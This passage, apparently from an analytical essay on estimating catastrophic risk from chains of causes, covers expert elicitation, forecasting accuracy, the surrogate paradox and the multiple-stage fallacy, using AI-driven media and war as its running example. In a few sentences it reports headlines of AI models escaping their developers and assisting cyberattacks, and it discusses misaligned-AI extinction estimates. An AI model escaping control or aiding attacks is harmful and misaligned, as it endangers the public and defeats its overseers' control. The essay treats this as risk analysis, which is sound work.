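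Researchers can narrow this down by retesting people some months after the experiment ends to measure how quickly the effect fades. Natural experiments that last for years also help. Neither method accounts for later changes in the feeds.

### From individuals to whole societies

When a whole country changes its media, the total effect can differ from the sum of the effects of each person changing alone. Similarly, a farmer who buys better seed earns more, but if every farmer buys it, the price of grain falls and they may all earn less.

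Some effects cancel out when many people are exposed. If both parties use chatbots to write attack advertisements, each may win over a few voters without changing the election result, although both sides could still end up angrier. Effects can also spread from person to person. Someone who sees fewer insults online may be kinder to relatives. If some of those relatives are in the comparison group, they become calmer too, and the experiment understates the feed's effect.

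A large change can also provoke a response. Politicians who lose attention on one platform may become more extreme on television, and newspapers may copy whatever now gets clicks. An experiment on a few thousand users is too small for a politician to notice, so it measures the effect of a feed while everyone else behaves as usual. Researchers can capture some of the spread by assigning whole towns instead of individuals. But national politics has no comparison group, and the response there could be large enough to reverse the sign of the effect. The range for this adjustment may therefore have to include zero or negative values.

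### Two tests for a single case

Process tracing is a method for finding out what caused an outcome in one case. As Bennett describes it, the researcher works like a detective, listing the plausible explanations and asking what traces each would have left: who should have told what to whom, and when. Evidence favours a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

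likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

After a hypothetical war between China and the United States, a historian claims that Beijing refused a compromise because it thought America was too divided to fight. Before opening the archives, the historian gives this claim a 40 per cent probability.

In a hoop test, the evaluator looks for evidence that must be present if the claim is true. Here, reports about American divisions must have reached the Chinese leadership before the decision. Finding them would support the claim only slightly, because embassies write such reports anyway, but their absence would almost rule it out. In a smoking-gun test, the evaluator looks for evidence that is unlikely unless the claim is true, such as minutes in which a leader gives American divisions as the reason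 for refusing. Finding such minutes would strongly support the claim, but failing to find them would weaken it only slightly, because leaders often don't record their reasons.

| Test | P(evidence) if the claim is true | P(evidence) if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found | The 40% becomes, if found | The 40% becomes, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.125 | 51% | 8% |
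| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.72 | 87% | 32% |

The table uses 0.95 rather than 1 because evidence that "must" appear in a hoop test can still be missing if records are destroyed or officials lie.

Putting numbers on the evidence also helps locate a disagreement. The 13 demands from Dara'a mentioned neither drought nor migrants. Someone who agrees with Selby and colleagues that protesters would have voiced any resentment of migrants might put the probability of this omission at 10 per cent if resentment mattered and 95 per cent if it did not, a ratio of 0.11. Someone who thinks resentful residents would have complained about the police instead might say 50 and 95 per cent, a ratio of 0.53. If both start with a 40 per cent probability that resentment mattered, the first ends at 7 per cent and the second at 26. They disagree about how protesters express resentment, which a researcher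 could study in other uprisings.

A researcher can multiply the ratios from several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. Ten newspaper articles that quote the same official are close to one piece of evidence. Bennett adds that each additional piece of the same kind of evidence tends to change the odds less, so at some point the researcher should look for a different kind.

Even very good process tracing gives the probability that a mechanism operated in one case, not how much the cause raises the risk in general. To get closer to a risk difference, researchers have to trace many cases, including crises that ended peacefully, because those would contain the evidence if division sometimes makes leaders too cautious to fight. Bennett also points out that people who evaluate a new programme can decide beforehand what evidence they will collect. Analysts studying the coming decade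 can likewise write down their hoop tests before anyone knows the results.

### Events that have never happened

Counting gives a frequency of zero for an event that has never happened, which is too low if the event is possible. The absence of events does, however, limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the probability of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). The upper 95 per cent bound is the rate at which this would have been only 5 per cent likely:

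e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

If an event has not happened in n years, the statistical "rule of three" puts the 95 per cent upper bound on its annual probability at about 3/n. No state has made a nuclear attack in the 81 years since August 1945, so the upper bound is 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent per year and 31 per cent over a decade. This is not a best estimate, because the record is also consistent with a rate as low as one in a million per year. Treating every possible rate as equally plausible at the start would give an average estimate of about 1/n, or 1.2 per cent per year, but that assumption gives a lot of weight to very high rates.

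The calculation assumes that the danger was the same in 1962 as in 1995 or 2026, although the number of nuclear-armed states, the size of their arsenals and the relations between them have all changed. The period it covers also begins just after the only two nuclear attacks in history. If we include Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event, the bound rises to about 4.7/81, or 5.9 per cent per year. Finally, a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to make the calculation, so our survival is weaker evidence that such a war is unlikely than it seems.

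For a conditional probability, the analyst counts occasions instead of years and solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. Ten crises without nuclear use would give an upper bound of 26 per cent per crisis. One crisis would give a bound of 95 per cent, which is almost uninformative. Hellman had only one crisis like the Cuban missile crisis to work with. The running example's link from great-power war to nuclear exchange has the same problem, because no two great powers have fought a full-scale war while both had nuclear weapons.

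*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns against inferring future risks only from past ones, which it calls the Lucretius problem. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of catastrophes that have not occurred, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. An American terrorism insurance programme already does part of this. It had insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. The paper recommends keeping the two groups independent, which seems wise because people who have just invented a vivid disaster are badly placed to judge its likelihood. The procedure might also uncover routes to catastrophe that nobody had listed. But it can't make the underwriters' probabilities accurate, and they would have no record of similar events to learn from.

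### How to ask experts

When the historical record has too little evidence to estimate a link, analysts ask experts, as Mach and colleagues did about climate and conflict. How they ask matters a great deal. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the question and answers alone. The group then sees everyone's answers, usually without names, and discusses why they differ. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these. Answering privately limits the influence of the most vocal expert, and the discussion lets experts correct misreadings of the question.

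Experts in an IDEA exercise typically give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. Relying on the best guess alone is risky. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) used a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the errors of single-number forecasts appear to have very fat tails, meaning a few are enormous. His simulations show that averages of such forecasts may never converge, however many experts take part. Suppose nine experts put the probability of an event at 0.1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 50 per cent. The mean is about 5 per cent, roughly fifty times the median of 0.1 per cent. A report should give the individual answers as well as the mean or median.

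Cooke is best known for a way of weighting experts by performance. The experts also answer calibration questions whose answers only the analyst knows. If an expert gives 90 per cent ranges for 20 such questions, about two of the true answers should fall outside them. An expert who misses nine is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated one would miss nine or more only about six times in 100,000. Cooke's method gives such an expert little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight, because otherwise people could score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

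This works best when the calibration questions resemble the real one. Someone could write good questions about next year's opinion polls for the link from media to hostility, but it is hard to think of any question with a known answer that tests the skill needed for the link from a nuclear exchange to permanent collapse. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists as one obstacle to modelling AI risk.

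Language models are a cheaper source of estimates than experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) compared nine cybersecurity experts with language models playing the role of experts. Both estimated how much AI would help with one kind of attack, and the human experts did so in two rounds with a discussion in between. The models' probabilities closely followed the humans', but for quantities, such as the number of attackers, the models often predicted much less help from AI. The models also gave narrower ranges, especially for more capable AI. Nobody yet knows which group was right, but the narrower ranges are a reason to be cautious about the models' estimates where evidence is scarce.

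The models are improving quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, finds that a good set-up around a model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. It also reports that 86 per cent of the winners of an autumn 2025 contest for forecasting bots combined several forecasts. However, fifty answers from one model, even in fifty different roles, are not independent opinions. Calibration questions for a model must concern events after its training, or its training data may contain the answers.

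### How accurate distant forecasts are

The best evidence on forecasts of human catastrophe comes from a 2022 tournament that included experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers, and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. In percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, partly because both gave extinction through nuclear war a lower probability. The experts' figure for extinction through AI was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent, a factor of eight. For nuclear war the figures were 0.55 and 0.074 per cent, a factor of seven. Ratios matter more than percentage-point differences when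 the probabilities in a chain are multiplied, and by ratio the groups disagreed about nuclear war almost as much as about AI.

Participants discussed their forecasts for four months and could earn money for persuasive arguments, but hardly anyone changed their mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when embarrassing feedback was far enough in the future. Consistent with this, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement.

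By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or a continuation of current trends. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it did not clearly beat predicting that trends would continue. These results support starting from a base rate and combining several people's estimates. They are less reassuring about forecasts of catastrophe, because predicting no change scores well in every year before a catastrophe.

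Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated technological progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Forecasts over a shorter period did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the score on a very hard mathematics test was 40 per cent and the actual score was 40.7 per cent, although forecasters underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. The two sets of forecasts involved different questions and people, so comparing them does not show how fast accuracy declines as forecasts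 look further ahead. Still, an estimate for 2036 that depends on AI's abilities needs a wide range.

The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their views about long-range risk were all close to zero. Weighting participants by that accuracy, as in Cooke's method, would therefore probably have changed the group's estimate of extinction risk very little. The next large batch of answers will come in 2030.

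The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a survey alongside the tournament, college graduates gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 5 per cent. When the organisers later showed people from the same sample examples of rare events and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. The examples may have lowered the answers, or the percentage format may have raised them. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but the organisers did not test this. Anyone asking an expert to estimate a link with a tiny probability should ask for it both as a percentage and as "1 in X", then ask the expert about any large discrepancy.

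### Conditional questions

Each link in a chain requires a conditional forecast, and there is very little evidence on how accurate these are. If the condition never occurs, nobody can score the forecast. Evaluators can still check whether an expert's answers are consistent. Suppose an expert puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent, the probability of a warning event at 10 per cent, and the risk of extinction if that event occurs at 20 per cent. These answers are inconsistent, because the event contributes 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 per cent, which is more than the total risk.

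In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for near-term events that would change people's minds about extinction from AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or did not happen. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much the answer would change the forecast on average, so a shocking but almost impossible event scores low. Among questions for 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites. The factor of nine is rough because it comes from only eight people making quick judgments about small probabilities.

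One of the highest-scoring events was a large failure of AI in public administration, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's people for over a year. This example also shows how a conditional forecast can mislead someone estimating a link. A forecaster might think extinction more likely after such a failure because it would reveal that AI was harder to control than people had believed. But the failure itself might make extinction less likely by frightening governments into regulating AI. For the running example, the analyst should therefore ask how likely a great-power war would be if the platforms switched their feeds in 2027, and how likely it would be in the same world if they did not.

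## Check that sound links make a sound chain

Good estimates for every link can still lead to a false conclusion. AI-driven media could make partisan hostility more likely, and partisan hostility could make war more likely, without AI-driven media making war more likely. This is because "raises the probability of" doesn't always carry over from A–B and B–C to A–C, as a transitive relation like "taller than" does. Multiplying the risk differences therefore gives the right answer only if the links join properly.

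### Correlations along a chain

A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to 1 (they move in perfect step). If A and B have a correlation of p, and B and C a correlation of q, the correlation r between A and C can lie anywhere in this range:

pq − √((1 − p²)(1 − q²)) ≤ r ≤ pq + √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

If p and q are both 0.5, r can be anywhere from −0.5 (0.25 − 0.75) to 1 (0.25 + 0.75). When p and q are positive, r is guaranteed to be positive only if p² + q² is greater than 1. If p and q are equal, each must exceed about 0.71.

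We can see why by picturing each variable as an arrow, and the correlation between two variables as the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.5 is then an angle of 60 degrees. If B is 60 degrees from A, and C is 60 degrees from B, C might point the same way as A or be 120 degrees from it, which is a correlation of −0.5. C is guaranteed to correlate positively with A only if the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees.

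Good Morning America gives a baseball example, which Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001. Among regular batters for the New York Yankees, those with more triples (hits that take the batter to third base) tended to have more hits overall, and those with more hits tended to have more home runs. But triples and home runs were negatively correlated, probably because triples need fast runners and home runs need strong hitters.

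*Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) considers what this limit means for variables investigated in different studies. Most evidence for risk-factor chains has this form, with one group of researchers studying media and hostility and another studying hostility and war. By the formula above, if the correlation between A and B equals the correlation between B and C, each must be about 0.87 to guarantee a correlation of at least 0.5 between A and C. Correlations in research on political attitudes are usually much lower.

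The two correlations are a reason to investigate the chain, but only weak evidence that it holds. The blog post *When is correlation transitive?* shows that if the A–B and B–C correlations are positive and nothing else is known, the A–C correlation tends to be positive too. The middle of its possible range is the product of the two correlations, or 0.25 in the example.

### A heart drug that worked on the wrong thing

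Replacing the correlations with causes does not solve the problem. Doctors often judge a treatment by a surrogate, an outcome that is quicker to measure than the final outcome patients care about. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better final outcome, yet the treatment makes the final outcome worse.

The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People who have had a heart attack often have premature heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) could suppress these beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. According to Veeva's record of the trial, 27 clinical centres began testing this in June 1987 and planned to randomize 4,400 patients.

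Each patient had at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Before the main trial, doctors tried the drugs on every patient and checked a recording of each patient's heartbeat. The *Preliminary report* (1989) reports that 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989. In 1,727 of them (75 per cent), one of the drugs suppressed the premature beats, and only these patients went on to the main trial. The organisers assigned them at random to a drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which.

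In April 1989 they stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. The final results for these two drugs, after an average of ten months, were:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 per cent on the drugs and 3.5 per cent on placebo. If the treated patients had died at the placebo rate, about 37 fewer would have died. The organisers continued with moricizine alone and, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), tried to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. They stopped that part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

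The evidence for the first link was about as good as such evidence gets, since every patient in the main trial had already responded to one of the drugs. The second link was only a correlation. Extra beats might have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death, but then suppressing them should have made no difference. More patients died, so the drugs must also have done harm in some other way, though the investigators could not say how. Most of the additional deaths came from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

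### How a join fails

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions, proposed by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, for judging whether a surrogate might mislead. Could the treatment harm patients by a route that avoids the surrogate? Could something else explain why the surrogate is correlated with the outcome? Does the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those for whom the surrogate matters? If the answer to all three is "probably not", a doctor can be more confident in the surrogate. The same questions work for a causal chain, with B as the surrogate.

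A second route from A to C can cancel or reverse the effect through B. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a treatment that improves survival through the surrogate (B) but also has a lethal side effect. If the side effect grows in proportion to the benefit, patients may gain nothing, although the surrogate still predicts which of them will live longer.

In the running example, AI in media increases hostility, which raises the probability of war by 0.05 percentage points. Suppose feeds also show voters so much footage of dead soldiers that leaders become slightly less willing to fight, which lowers the probability of war by 0.1 percentage points. AI in media then lowers the probability of war by 0.05 percentage points overall, even though both links in the chain are real. This is especially likely with long chains, because their effects are so small that a minor direct effect can outweigh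 them.

A shared cause of B and C can be just as misleading. Suppose that half of all decades contain an economic slump, and that severe hostility occurs in 80 per cent of the decades with a slump and 20 per cent of the others. Hostility makes leaders cautious, so it lowers the probability of war by one point either way:

| | Probability of war with severe hostility | Probability of war without it |
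|---|---|---|
| Slump | 6% | 7% |
| No slump | 2% | 3% |

A researcher who ignores slumps will find war in 5.2 per cent of hostile decades (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2) and 3.8 per cent of the rest (0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 3). Hostility will appear to raise the probability of war by 1.4 percentage points, although it actually lowers it by one, so a feed that increased hostility would make war less likely. A shared cause might also explain why experiments that lowered partisan dislike did not change people's attitudes to democracy.

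The third kind of failure can occur even if perfect experiments established both links. Imagine 2,000 voters, of whom 1,800 only read about politics and 200 organise campaigns. A new feed makes 360 of the readers hostile to the other party and doesn't affect the organisers, so it raises the probability that a voter is hostile by an average of 18 percentage points. Hostility never leads a reader to write to Congress demanding a harder line on China, but it raises an organiser's probability of writing by 50 points, which averages 5 points across all voters. Multiplying the two averages predicts 2,000 × 0.18 × 0.05 = 18 more letters, but the feed produces none because it made only readers hostile.

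Now suppose the feed also makes 20 of the organisers less hostile. It still raises hostility by 17 points on average, and the multiplication predicts 17 more letters. In fact there are 10 fewer. The correct formula is:

effect of A on C = (average effect of A on B) × (average effect of B on C) + covariance of the two effects

The covariance measures whether A has its largest effects on the same people as B does. Here it is −0.0135, which turns a predicted effect of 0.0085 per voter into −0.005. It can also be positive. If feeds mostly anger people who are already active in politics, the chain's effect will be larger than the product.

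When the chain concerns a country, the cases to compare are possible versions of the decade rather than voters. AI in media might cause severe hostility within the United States mainly in versions with no serious foreign crisis, when people have more time for disputes at home. The extra hostility would then rarely lead to war, because there would be no such crisis to escalate.

### A dog bite and a boulder

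Philosophers have argued for decades about whether causation is transitive. In an example by Michael McDermott, a man plans to set off a bomb by pressing a button with his right forefinger. The day before, a dog bites the finger off, so he uses his left hand, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press the button with his left hand, and that press caused the explosion. But it would be strange to say that the bite caused the explosion.

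The two halves of the story use different contrasts. The bite determined which hand he pressed the button with, while the explosion depended on whether he pressed it at all. A causal chain about politics can have the same problem. AI in media might move a country from 2.9 to 3.1 on V-Dem's scale of hostility, while a study of hostility and war compares countries at 1 with countries at 4. Both findings would be about "hostility", but they might still not form a chain from AI to war.

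David Lewis accepted that the first event in such stories is a cause of the last. He defined causation as a chain in which each later event depends on the one before it, in that it would not have happened otherwise. This definition makes causation transitive. But even on Lewis's view, the explosion did not depend on the bite, since the bomb would have gone off anyway. A risk-factor argument is about how much the catastrophe depends on the harm, so it can't rely on the transitivity of causation in Lewis's sense.

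In another standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival. It created the danger and also prompted the response that averted it. Harms from AI may sometimes work the same way.

### Harms that provoke a response

A countervailing path is a route by which the same starting harm lowers the risk. A hiker who ducks a falling boulder avoids only that boulder, but if the near miss leads him to buy a helmet, he is safer from the next one too. Similarly, if a serious AI accident leads to a law that also prevents worse accidents, the first accident may have lowered the total risk.

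Bales sets such cases aside because he expects the harmful interactions to dominate in scenarios where things go badly wrong. That is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't tell us how common such scenarios are. He also concedes in a note that AI could increase a government's capacity if officials used it well. His point about exhausted institutions is a stronger reply, because a few visible harms might make a society more careful, but a long series could leave it defeatist.

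The countervailing path could have a much larger effect than the harmful one. Ord's estimate of the risk from unaligned AI comes to roughly 10,000 in a million per decade. Suppose that visible AI harms raise the probability of a lasting safety law by five percentage points, and that the law would cut this risk by a tenth. The harms would reduce the risk by 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 in a million, compared with the one in a million they add through hostility and war. The numbers are invented, but the path through regulation has fewer links than the path through war, and it acts on what Ord considers a much larger risk. This wouldn't make the harms desirable, because a government could pass the same law without them.

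The events of 2026 show how strongly the public can react. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety newsletter *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention surged, and that the heads of leading AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown.

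Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post drew over 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had drawn about one million in two days. Fortune observed that the argument was nearly the same but the political climate had changed. An estimate of such a warning's effect based on the February resignation would have been badly wrong by September.

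Polls over the following month found widespread concern. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported little confidence in either party to manage the technology. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which covered the same poll, reported that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

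It is less clear that harms caused this concern. Coxon was warning about the future, but his post followed a summer in which, according to headlines in the AI Safety Newsletter (2026), models had escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic and AI was assisting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Both points suggest that visible harms played a part, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the warnings.

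Most of this reaction doesn't count as a countervailing path for the running example, because escaped models and resignations would presumably alarm people at either level of AI in media. The reaction matters more for Bales's and Kasirzadeh's arguments, which include cyberattacks and accidents among the harms.

### Whether the responses last

Some of the year's responses were brief. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release on 9 June. The government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, but by then it had decided to restrict access to an OpenAI model.

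Other responses may do little to reduce the danger. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that New York's governor paused construction of new data centres over 50 megawatts for one year. This might slow AI slightly, but companies can build in other states, and the order doesn't require anyone to make a model safer.

Concern about AI also meets organised resistance. According to an NPR report carried by WYSU in June (2026), groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $15 million on messages about the congressional candidate Alex Bores. Groups tied to OpenAI's investors opposed him, and groups backed by Anthropic defended him. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes the companies as going "full speed ahead" while asking for regulation or a global pause. Investors were not deterred either. *Anthropic Accused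 of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81 billion on the stock market on 19 November, a day after critics published a statement that now has more than 1,000 signatories.

Still, the reaction continued after the polls. Later headlines in the AI Safety Newsletter report a dialogue on AI between the United States and China, an accord between six AI companies and the White House, and midterm elections that favoured pro-regulation candidates. Two months of political effects is more than a sceptic might have expected from a post on X. It is too early to know whether any of this will lower the risk of catastrophe. Laws can outlast the attention that produced them, but voluntary promises often don't. An analyst should therefore estimate separately how likely a response is, how long it will last and how much it will help.

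A response can also make the original harm worse. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. If AI safety becomes another issue the parties fight over, public concern could increase the hostility in B.

### A checklist for each join

An analyst can apply four checks wherever two links meet. The right-hand column shows them applied to partisan hostility, which connects the link from AI in media to the link to war.

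| Check | Question | Possible problem in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Same variable | Does the first link change the thing that the second link starts from, and by a similar amount? | Experiments measure feelings towards the other party, but V-Dem's scale describes how supporters behave towards each other |
| Same population | Does the cause change the middle state in the cases where it matters for the outcome? | Feeds may anger voters who have no influence over decisions about war |
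| Same period | Does the effect last until the next link needs it, and does the evidence for both links come from similar times? | An effect measured over six weeks may have faded before a crisis that comes years later |
| No bypass | Could the cause reach the outcome by another route, or could something else produce both the middle state and the outcome? | Fake videos and war footage could affect war directly, and a slump could increase both hostility and the risk of war |

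If a join fails a check, it may be possible to measure the later outcome directly, as the heart trial did by counting deaths as well as heartbeats. Nobody can run an experiment that counts great-power wars, but researchers who change people's feeds could ask them whether they support using force against China and how they feel about the other party. If hostility falls and support for force stays the same, that is evidence against the chain, even if both links looked sound on their own. Where no such test is possible, the analyst should widen the range for the combined effect, and include negative values if a bypass could plausibly reverse the effect.

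## Combine the links and carry the uncertainty through

Once the links join properly, the analyst can multiply their probabilities to get a single figure. That figure can be wrong by a factor of thousands if the analyst ignores how the states depend on each other. A result such as one in a million also does not show how uncertain each link was.

### The chain rule

The chain rule gives the probability that several things all happen:

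P(B and C and D and E) = P(B) × P(C | B) × P(D | B and C) × P(E | B, C and D)

Each factor assumes that all the earlier states have happened. A common mistake is to multiply the unconditional probabilities. In the running example, with AI in media at its present level, the unconditional probabilities are 0.45 for hostility, 0.0345 for war, 0.00845 for a nuclear exchange and 0.000169 for catastrophe. Their product is about 0.02 in a million. The correct sequence probability is about 38 in a million, some 1,700 times as large, because a nuclear exchange is much more likely in a decade with a great-power war than in a typical one.

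An earlier state can also be evidence about the world that changes the odds of later ones. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. The probability of ten heads in a row is one half, not 1 in 1,024, because every toss matches the first. A war between America and China would show that deterrence had failed, and perhaps that the leaders were more reckless than they had seemed. Reckless leaders are more likely to use nuclear weapons. An expert who estimates the probability that such a war leads to a nuclear exchange therefore has to imagine the kind of world in which the war would break out, not just the present world with a war added.

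### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each, and 0.5 to the sixth power is 1.6 per cent. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* objects that the choice of six stages was arbitrary. Four stages would have given 6 per cent, and eight 0.4 per cent.

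Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made this forecast his main example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability and multiplies them, and the outcome looks very unlikely. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance that Trump would pass the last two, but prediction markets gave him a 74 per cent chance of the nomination.

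Yudkowsky argues that the main problem is poor conditioning. Silver probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already won a string of primaries. This is difficult even for people who know the chain rule, because imagining a surprising event changes our beliefs much less than experiencing it.

People are also reluctant to use high probabilities. The market price of 74 per cent implied something like 90 per cent for one of the remaining stages and 80 per cent for the other, and a commentator who gave those figures would have sounded overconfident. The effect of this caution grows with the number of stages. If an event is 90 per cent likely and is divided into 20 stages, each stage must have an average probability of about 99.5 per cent. A forecaster who says 95 per cent for each stage will get 36 per cent for the whole.

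The last error is treating an optional stage as required. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference page on the argument, points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention. In the running example, requiring a great-power war before any nuclear exchange would leave out the exchanges that begin with a false alarm.

Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Silver later made this point himself, but Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he also called his early forecasts overconfident and admitted that they weren't based on a statistical model. He thought 10 or 15 per cent would have been appropriate, according to *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016). Raising each of the six stages from 50 to 70 per cent would have given about 12 per cent (0.7⁶).

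A simple consistency check could have exposed the problem in 2015. NECSI's *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* notes that every candidate faced difficulties, not only Trump. If each of the 17 main candidates had to win all six coin tosses, their chances would add up to 27 per cent, although one of them was almost certain to win the nomination.

### When dividing a claim helps

The chain rule of probability is a theorem, so dividing a claim into stages can't be a mistake in itself. The danger is that people will assign the wrong probabilities to the stages. But if they don't divide the claim, they can easily overlook how many separate things must happen for it to be true.

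Yudkowsky called one estimate of the chance that cryonics will work an "egregious" case of the fallacy. (Cryonics means freezing people who have died in the hope that future doctors can revive them.) Jeff Kaufman, who made the estimate, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found them all far less likely than the main one, and he had wanted cryonics to work. But he conceded that the first version of his model had so many entries for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75 per cent chance of failure.

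Kaufman adds that businesses use the same method successfully when they estimate how many website visitors will click, then register, then pay. This is good evidence that the method works where people can measure each step, but weaker evidence that it works for cryonics or nuclear war, where they can't. A closer precedent is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team. The discussion under Yudkowsky's post includes a quote from a participant who said the team's best forecasters divided questions this way all the time.

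A newer dispute shows that intending to condition each probability on the earlier steps isn't always enough. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent by multiplying five probabilities: that people build superintelligence (90 per cent), that ordinary training fails to align it (30), that better methods also fail (30), that no near miss leads the world to shut it down (40), and that it can then kill or disempower everyone (80). Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused him of all three errors Yudkowsky describes. Bentham's Bulldog had already said that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the earlier safeguards.

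But he seems not to have conditioned enough, because both figures are 30 per cent. If ordinary training had failed, alignment would be harder than he expects, and better methods would be more likely to fail as well. Raising the second figure from 30 to 60 per cent doubles the total to 5.2 per cent. The chain also leaves out people who misuse an AI that does what they want. According to Harms, Bentham's Bulldog gives this a probability of 8 per cent, so by his own estimates misuse is about three times as dangerous as the route he divided into stages.

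### Too many routes

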